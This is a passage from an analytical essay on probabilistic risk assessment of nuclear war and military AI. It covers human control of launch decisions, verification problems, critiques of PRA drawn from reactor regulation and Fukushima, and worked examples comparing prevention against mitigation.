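Messmer suggests extending the Biden–Xi commitment to all nuclear-armed states, or asking each to make its own statement if a joint one is too difficult. Su and colleagues report that officials of states without nuclear weapons fear that promising human control could make a human decision to use the weapons seem legitimate. Because of such doubts, the United States dropped the principle of human control from a 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other countries' support.

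Human control also has no agreed definition. US policy, for example, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for advanced conventional weapons and sets a higher standard for nuclear ones. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Liao also noted a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or escalate a war. An event tree would supply such scenarios even if nobody could agree on its probabilities.

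### How could anyone check?

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance with the November agreement, which operations count as major, or how much human participation is enough. An inspector could perhaps confirm that a launch requires a person to enter a code, but entering the code would not show whether that person had examined the evidence or simply accepted a machine's recommendation. A state could also change the software after the inspector left.

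If AI Frontiers is right that leaders do not want to give up the decision to launch, the part of the promise that keeps this decision in human hands may need little checking, because states would gain nothing by breaking it. States are more tempted to use AI for lower-level tasks, such as processing warnings and suggesting targets, which it could do faster than an enemy's officers. The 2024 statement does not cover those tasks, and the 2026 agreement is too vague to show where the limit lies.

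A numerical limit would be harder to verify. Another government would need to see how the warning system is built, its failure records and its crews' test results, which it could also use to plan an attack or a deception. It would also have to accept the assumptions behind the calculation. In the example, a state that assumed automatic checks miss 1 in 10,000 false threats instead of 1 in 1,000 could report a tenth of the risk, and an outsider could not easily show that the assumption was wrong.

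Each state could have its own independent reviewers make the assessment in secret. Su and colleagues mention a 2022 US "fail-safe" review of nuclear systems and suggest that future reviews cover failures of AI models. States that cooperate on nuclear matters could develop common methods for assessing AI risks. Rivals could then compare how they test their systems without exchanging the results, though each would have to trust the other to act on its own results.

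Rules about visible behaviour would be easier to verify than either human control or a probability. Su and colleagues point to a 1972 agreement that set rules for how US and Soviet ships and aircraft should behave near each other at sea. Each side could see whether the other followed them. A similar agreement could require a government to contact its rival over a dedicated line whenever its warning system reported an attack that it could not confirm. The rival would know whether a call came, and would usually know that it had not attacked, but it would learn of an unreported false alarm only if the information leaked.

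## Do these models draw attention away from limiting the damage of failures?

Measures against a catastrophe either make a failure less likely, which is prevention, or limit the harm once a safeguard or a decision has failed, which is mitigation. Prevention includes a second sensor that exposes false alarms, while mitigation includes evacuation plans for the towns around a reactor and food reserves for the years after a nuclear war.

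Critics of PRA say that analysts dwell on whatever they can easily count, that people who read a finished diagram forget what it leaves out, and that once a calculation gives a failure a low probability, debate ends and nobody prepares seriously for it. These charges rest on different evidence and need different remedies.

### Counting what is easy to count

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on arms control lists a fixation on countable risks, such as the rate of false alarms, as one danger. *Beyond the Triplet* (Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni, 2026) makes a broader criticism. It accepts that PRA has helped engineers build safer systems, but argues that PRA favours quantified features over others that may matter as much, such as who bears the harm, whether those people agreed to the exposure, and damage that builds up slowly. The paper's argument is about how engineers think,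 and it does not measure how analysts spend their time.

A break-in described by the National Academies shows what such an analyst could miss. In 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters got through three layers of alarmed fencing at Y-12, a nuclear site in Tennessee that stores enough highly enriched uranium for thousands of bombs. They hammered on the storage building and sang peace songs before a guard confronted them. To save money, the site had combined a new alarm system with the old one, and false alarms had become about ten times as common.

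Suppose that each of the three fences detects an intruder 90% of the time, independently of the others (these figures are invented). All three would miss an intruder once in 1,000 attempts. But if guards who are used to false alarms respond promptly to only half of the real ones, intruders get through about half the time. An analyst who counted only the sensors would underestimate the intruders' chance of success by a factor of about 500.

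Dividing a scenario into steps can also direct attention to the uncertain ones. The US National Nuclear Security Administration told the National Academies that it splits the path to nuclear terrorism into acquiring, processing, fabricating and using the material. It can then concentrate its research on the steps with the greatest uncertainty or the largest effect. An organisation that works this way would do more research on a human decision whose probability nobody can estimate.

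Hellman makes a similar case for applying PRA to nuclear deterrence. He considers finding neglected dangers at least as important a use of PRA as estimating the total risk. He expects it to highlight some dangers that have no readily available failure rates. Some of these are political, such as alliances that could draw a great power into a small dispute. Another is the authority that armed subordinates hold. When American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin in 1961, any of the tank commanders could have started a firefight.

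### What the diagram leaves out

The best evidence that readers forget what a diagram omits is an experiment in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). Participants saw a fault tree for a car that fails to start and estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. One group saw the full tree, which had six specific branches, such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system, and a seventh labelled "all other problems". A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism.

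People who saw the full tree attributed 39% of failures to those three branches and 7.8% to "all other problems". The second group should therefore have attributed about 46.8% to "all other problems", but they attributed 14%. They assigned most of the missing failures to the specific branches they were shown, so they judged a weak battery, for example, to be a much more common cause than the first group did.

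The participants were college students. Fischhoff and colleagues also found this insensitivity in experienced mechanics, though the mechanics allowed for more of the missing causes.

The result casts doubt on catch-all categories like Kaplan and Garrick's "other". People in the experiment had such a category and still gave it less than a third of the weight it should have had. For reactors, analysts can at least check their estimate for this category against many years of operation. For AI systems that have existed for months, they have to rely on the kind of judgement that failed in the experiment.

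Fischhoff and colleagues also found that participants judged a cause to be more important when the diagram showed it as two branches instead of one. Models of nuclear war often split the warning system into many parts and show the leader's decision as a single box. If policymakers respond to diagrams as the participants did, they may underrate the leader's decision because of how the analyst drew the diagram. Nobody seems to have tested this on policymakers.

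The experiment shows that a short diagram misleads people more than a full one, but not that people would remember more causes with no diagram, the usual situation in arms control. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article suggests several remedies, including systematic methods for listing scenarios, a search through past near misses, and "plural analysis", in which analysts approach the same question in more than one way. It says analysts may still be unable to produce a reasonably complete list when human actions play a key role.

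### When a low number ends the debate

People inside the nuclear industry worried early on about the effect of low risk estimates. *Quantitative Safety Analysis*, a report from a US nuclear laboratory, presents a flexible method that its developers hoped would prevent the "false sense of security provided by a single numerical answer".

In *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), the sociologist John Downer describes how nuclear officials and experts defended their reliability calculations after the 2011 accident in Japan. Some said the calculations had not really failed, because the tsunami was larger than the plant was designed to withstand. Others argued that Japan's assessments had no bearing on those of other countries, that people at the plant had broken the rules, or that engineers had since corrected the mistakes. With these defences, almost no accident could count as evidence against the method.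 Downer worries that officials who trust the calculations see little need to plan for a disaster.

Events before the accident partly support him. In 1992 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission judged severe accidents so improbable that it left additional precautions to the power companies' discretion. But a later calculation could have led to better preparations. In 2008 engineers working for the plant's owner, TEPCO, estimated that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, more than twice the height assumed in the plant's design. Managers postponed action and asked for more study.

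Lee Clarke, another sociologist, studied the emergency plans themselves. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), he calls many of them "fantasy documents", because organisations write them to persuade the public that they could control a disaster they have never experienced. The oil industry had a detailed plan for a large spill in Alaska's Prince William Sound, but recovered only a small part of the oil after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989.

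Clarke's cases do not show that risk calculations caused the poor preparation. They do suggest that writing more emergency plans may not correct overconfidence, because a plan that nobody has equipped or rehearsed can be as falsely reassuring as a low probability.

Troxell and colleagues draw on the political theorist Langdon Winner to argue that even the word "risk" can delay action. If a community calls a store of chemicals a hazard, the natural response is to remove it, but if everyone calls it a risk, critics have to prove that the risk is unacceptable, and the chemicals may stay where they are during years of analysis.

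In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) accuse AI companies of presenting a "veneer of safety" while pressing for rapid military use of their systems. Their complaint is similar to the previous one, but they propose using more numbers, chosen by different people. They want legislatures, courts and civil society to decide how much risk is tolerable, and engineers to show that a system stays within the limit.

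They take this division of labour from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped pioneer PRA. Starr held that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with measuring the risk. He proposed, for example, that nobody should face more than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of being killed by nuclear power, roughly the level of risk people accept in everyday life. An engineer can calculate whether a plant meets that limit, but it is a political question whether the limit is right.

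In Khlaaf and Myers West's view, AI companies have taken over both jobs. In their safety frameworks, the companies promise, for instance, that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without defining the term or saying what probability would be low enough. Industrial safety standards, by contrast, set numerical limits. At the strictest of four common levels, a protective system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and at the most lenient, once in every 10.

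So their paper is evidence that an undefined promise of safety can close debate just as well as a number can. Such a promise is also harder to disprove. Outsiders can at least test a published limit, such as the numerical one on accidental launches, even when the test shows that nobody can demonstrate compliance.

A high estimate of risk can also end an argument, when an organisation dislikes the result and gives up the method that produced it. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the agency turned to qualitative safety methods after an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low chance of success. It came to appreciate probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) only after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

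A limit chosen in advance offers some protection against this. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written by a former ExxonMobil engineer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an example from the Manhattan Project. Some of the project's scientists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Before anyone had calculated the chance of this, the physicist Arthur Compton decided that he would leave the project if it was higher than 3 in a million. The engineer knows of no major AI company that has published a comparable figure for the risk that remains after its safeguards.

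The severity score of 1.85 in the preprint on losing control of AI is the clearest example in AI risk modelling of a low number that falsely reassures readers about the damage. But the fault is arithmetical, and a reviewer can find it because the calculation is public.

### Removing the hazard instead

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues against using PRA in very complex situations and recommends eliminating risks where possible and making systems simpler. Her 2012 book, *Engineering a Safer World*, emphasises that accidents can result from interactions between parts that are all working as designed. An analyst who adds up the failure rates of the parts will miss these accidents.

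For example, if a state stores its nuclear warheads separately from its missiles, its leader cannot launch them within minutes of a false alarm. The risk model can then leave out the probability that the leader would believe the alarm, which is its least certain number.

But removing one hazard may create another. A state that stores its warheads apart from its missiles might rush to reunite them in a crisis, and an enemy might attack before it finished. A government needs at least a rough idea of which danger is greater to choose between storing the warheads separately and keeping them ready. Other hazards can't be eliminated by design. For example, a government can make fraud harder, but it can't remove the people who might commit it.

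The engineer writing for MIRI applies Leveson's kind of reasoning to AI. In the oil and chemical industries, assessments of accidents that could kill many people normally lead to several layers of both prevention and mitigation. The engineer thinks mitigation would mostly fail against a hostile superintelligence, so the best course is not to build a superintelligence until people know how to do it safely. Anyone who shares that view has a reason to concentrate on prevention, even if no model has drawn their attention away from mitigation.

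Even this argument relies on rough guesses. The engineer expects an international ban on superintelligence to cut the risk of extinction by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in alignment research to cut it by another factor of 10. The engineer ranks the ban first because of these guesses.

### What happened in reactor regulation

US nuclear regulation has the longest record of using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in government. In the early 1970s, regulators concentrated on one type of accident, a sudden break in the largest pipe that carries cooling water. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 found that smaller leaks and other disturbances contributed more to the risk, and that human error was a major contributor.

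A review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the study's general method in 1978 but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. The accident at Three Mile Island two months later combined a small leak with human error, the kind of accident to which the study had drawn attention.

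The NRC then required better control rooms, clearer emergency procedures and more training. The accident would probably have led to these changes even without PRA. But according to NASA's handbook, the nuclear industry also began to use PRA to assess safety after the Three Mile Island accident. PRA also led to human reliability analysis, and the National Academies note that analysts have since extended PRA to management errors.

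So PRA increased the amount of work on operators' mistakes. This history is evidence against the charge that PRA draws attention away from human behavior, at least for routine tasks. It is much weaker evidence about deliberate choices, which human reliability analysis mostly leaves out.

The record on mitigation is more mixed. In 1980 the NRC required emergency plans covering people within about 10 miles of each reactor. A federal task force had chosen that distance based partly on the Reactor Safety Study's calculations of how far dangerous doses might spread. In 1988 the NRC asked every plant's owner to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and most of them used PRA to do so.

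The NRC also took steps to stop low probability estimates from replacing other safeguards. Under its 1995 policy, PRA should complement traditional engineering rules and support defence in depth. Its 1998 guidance on licence changes calls for a reasonable balance among preventing core damage, preventing containment failure and limiting the consequences of an accident. A plant's owner therefore cannot justify weakening the containment merely by calculating that the core is unlikely to melt.

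Analysts of American nuclear plants have put far more effort into the start of an accident than into its consequences for the public, which also supports the critics. Plant operators routinely calculate the chance of core damage, but full studies of the harm outside a plant are rare. In 1990 the NRC published one that covered five plants, and it did not begin another for about two decades.

The other case followed Fukushima. The NRC ordered every plant to prepare portable pumps, generators and other equipment for emergencies more severe than it was designed to handle. In 2012 its staff also recommended a filter for reactors similar to Fukushima's, to trap radioactive material if operators had to release gas from the containment. The estimated benefits did not cover the cost, largely because severe accidents seemed so improbable, so the staff justified the recommendation by defence in depth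 instead. The commissioners did not adopt the recommendation, and in 2015 they stopped work on a rule that might have required filters.

That decision is close to what the critics describe, because a low probability made a mitigation measure look like poor value. Suppose a filter would prevent $5 billion of damage in a severe accident (the figures here are invented). If the chance of such an accident is 1 in 100,000 a year, the filter is worth $50,000 a year, but if the true chance is 1 in 1,000, it is worth $5 million a year. Whether the commissioners were right depends on how accurate the probability was, and that probability depends partly on what operators would do in an emergency.

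### How far the evidence goes

Neither the critics nor the defenders of PRA compare how organisations divided money and staff between prevention and mitigation before and after adopting PRA. The fault tree experiment shows that omissions distort people's judgement in a laboratory task. Downer and Clarke describe particular cases, most of which became famous because something went wrong. Sociologists would rarely study a risk assessment that prompted good preparations, so such successes are probably underrepresented.

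The filter decision is the closest thing to direct evidence that these models draw government attention away from limiting damage. But it concerns only one measure, and the agency had ordered other mitigation measures just a few years earlier.

In nuclear strategy, PRA cannot have drawn much attention away from limiting damage, because governments barely use it there. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, arms control negotiators generally do not use formal risk assessments, and Hellman writes that PRA has not received serious consideration in US nuclear strategy. If governments have neglected food reserves or emergency planning for nuclear war, the main cause must be something else, perhaps cost, secrecy or a belief that nothing would help.

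For AI, both the models and the laws that call for them are too new to have a track record. The cyberattack models include the damage from each successful attack, so a company could use them to study the effect of backups or faster recovery. But Murray and colleagues built them mainly to estimate how much AI would help attackers, and a developer who uses them for that will naturally think first about restricting the AI.

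### Should action wait for a number?

Some people think the dangers of nuclear weapons are so obvious that calculating the risk is unnecessary. Hellman and Cerf (2021) debated this in *An existential discussion*. Vinton Cerf, who co-invented the internet's basic protocols, argued that "Numbers are not needed" for people to see that the risk is unacceptable.

The former US defence secretary James Schlesinger expected the United States to need nuclear deterrence more or less for ever, while Robert McNamara, who had held the same post, thought that nuclear weapons combined with human fallibility would destroy nations. Hellman argued that nobody can judge between such general statements, but that other people could examine the figures if each man stated how high he thought the risk was and the highest risk he would accept. If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, as Hellman estimated, a child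 born today would more likely than not experience one. Even at 0.1% a year, the chance over a lifetime would be almost 10%.

Cerf replied that mathematical arguments confuse many people and that others can twist the numbers to support any conclusion. He preferred Hellman's own analogy, in which a man wearing a vest packed with explosives sits down next to you. He says he is not a suicide bomber, because the two buttons that set off the vest are in Washington and Moscow. You would get away as fast as you could, without first estimating the chance that someone would press a button.

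They also disagreed about what persuades governments to act. Hellman thought that efforts to reduce the risk would languish until someone showed that it was clearly unacceptable. Cerf expected people to dispute any figure, however high. Neither offered evidence from a case in which an estimate had, or had not, persuaded a government.

Both wanted urgent action, but one reached that conclusion with a numerical estimate and the other without one. Cerf is right that a government need not wait for an estimate before taking cheap and obviously useful steps, such as improving a hotline. But he also suggests that any risk of a global nuclear exchange is unacceptable, which does not help a government choose between measures, since almost all of them leave some risk.

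Hellman's total has the same weakness. A figure of 1% a year does not show how much of the danger comes from false alarms and how much from deliberate escalation, so a government that accepted it would still not know which to address first.

The National Academies' 2023 report similarly warns that an estimate of the overall risk of nuclear war may have "little or no policy relevance", particularly if decision-makers cannot or will not account for its large uncertainties. The report sees more value in narrower questions, such as how reliable command communications and a country's nuclear stockpile are, how quickly the materials in a weapon degrade, whether a detector at a border crossing will pick up a given level of radiation, and which nuclear facilities to inspect and how often.

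This is sensible advice for an agency choosing which detector to buy. Yet nearly all the examples concern equipment or materials, and the committee's assignment did not include analysing leaders' launch decisions. If governments follow the advice, they will learn most about the parts of the problem that were already easiest to count. They could reduce this imbalance by adding narrow questions about people, such as how often officers accept a false warning when a display presents it a particular way.

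The National Academies also suggest that comparing options may be more useful than estimating absolute risks, and easier to explain. But to compare two options, an analyst generally has to start from an absolute risk and work out how each option would change it. Whether a guess about human behaviour makes the comparison unreliable depends on which part of the model the options change.

### When the unknown human probability matters

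Suppose a convincing false alarm reaches a national leader once a decade on average, and the leader launches in response with an unknown probability *p*. False alarms then cause 0.1 × *p* wars a year. A measure that halves the number of alarms reaching the leader would prevent 0.05 × *p* wars a year, and one that cuts it by 30% would prevent 0.03 × *p*. The first measure is better whatever *p* is, because both figures are proportional to *p*.

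As with the better sensor in the earlier missile example, this holds only if neither measure changes *p*. If halving the alarms raised *p* from 10% to 15%, the risk would fall by only 25%, and the other measure would be better. Even when *p* cancels, the comparison doesn't show whether either measure is worth its cost.

Now suppose there is a separate risk of war, unrelated to false alarms, of 0.001 a year, and the government can afford either to halve the alarms or to remove this separate risk. Halving the alarms is better only if

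0.05 × *p* > 0.001, so *p* > 2%

Here the better choice depends on the human probability, *p*. After five alarms without a launch, the zero-event formula gives a mean estimate for *p* of 8% or 14%, depending on the prior, so the government should halve the number of alarms. After 50 alarms without a launch, the estimate is 1.0% or 1.9%, so the government should remove the separate risk instead.

A third option is mitigation, such as a hypothetical programme that halves the harm from a nuclear war, whatever its cause. If a war with half the harm counts as half a war, the three options compare as follows.

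| Chance of launch per alarm (*p*) | Halve the false alarms | Remove the separate risk | Halve the harm from any war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 100 | 55 |
| 1% | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 2% | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| 10% | 500 | 100 | 550 |

*Wars prevented, or the equivalent in reduced harm, per 100,000 years*

Halving the harm is better than halving the number of false alarms in every row, because it gives the same benefit for wars that start with a false alarm and also reduces the harm from all other wars. It is also the best of the three options whenever *p* is above 1%. If *p* could be anything from 0.1% to 10%, it would also be the choice under robust optimisation, because its worst case is the least bad.

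The advantage grows if the model is incomplete. Suppose the analyst has overlooked another route to war with a risk of 0.002 a year. Halving the harm from any war would do as much good as preventing another 100 wars per 100,000 years, while the other two measures would do nothing about the overlooked route. An analyst who leaves out scenarios therefore undervalues mitigation in particular, and Fischhoff and colleagues' experiment suggests that readers of the analysis will not correct the mistake.

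All this depends on how well the mitigation works. Halving the harm from a nuclear war may be far beyond any government's ability. If the programme reduced the harm by only 10%, it would not be the best of the three options at any value of *p*.

An analyst can also calculate the value of learning *p*. If the true value is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, the average is about 5%, and halving the alarms would prevent about 250 wars per 100,000 years on average, more than removing the separate risk would. A government that learned the true value first would halve the alarms if *p* were 10% and remove the separate risk if it were 0.1%, preventing an average of 300. Perfect knowledge of the leader's behaviour would therefore prevent about 50 more wars per 100,000 years, which is less than the benefit of removing the separate risk.

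Mitigation can change people's behaviour as well. A leader who expected most of the population to survive might be more willing to launch, and a rival might see a large shelter programme as preparation for a first strike. If the programme in the example raised *p* from 10% to 20%, its benefit would fall from 550 wars per 100,000 years to 50.
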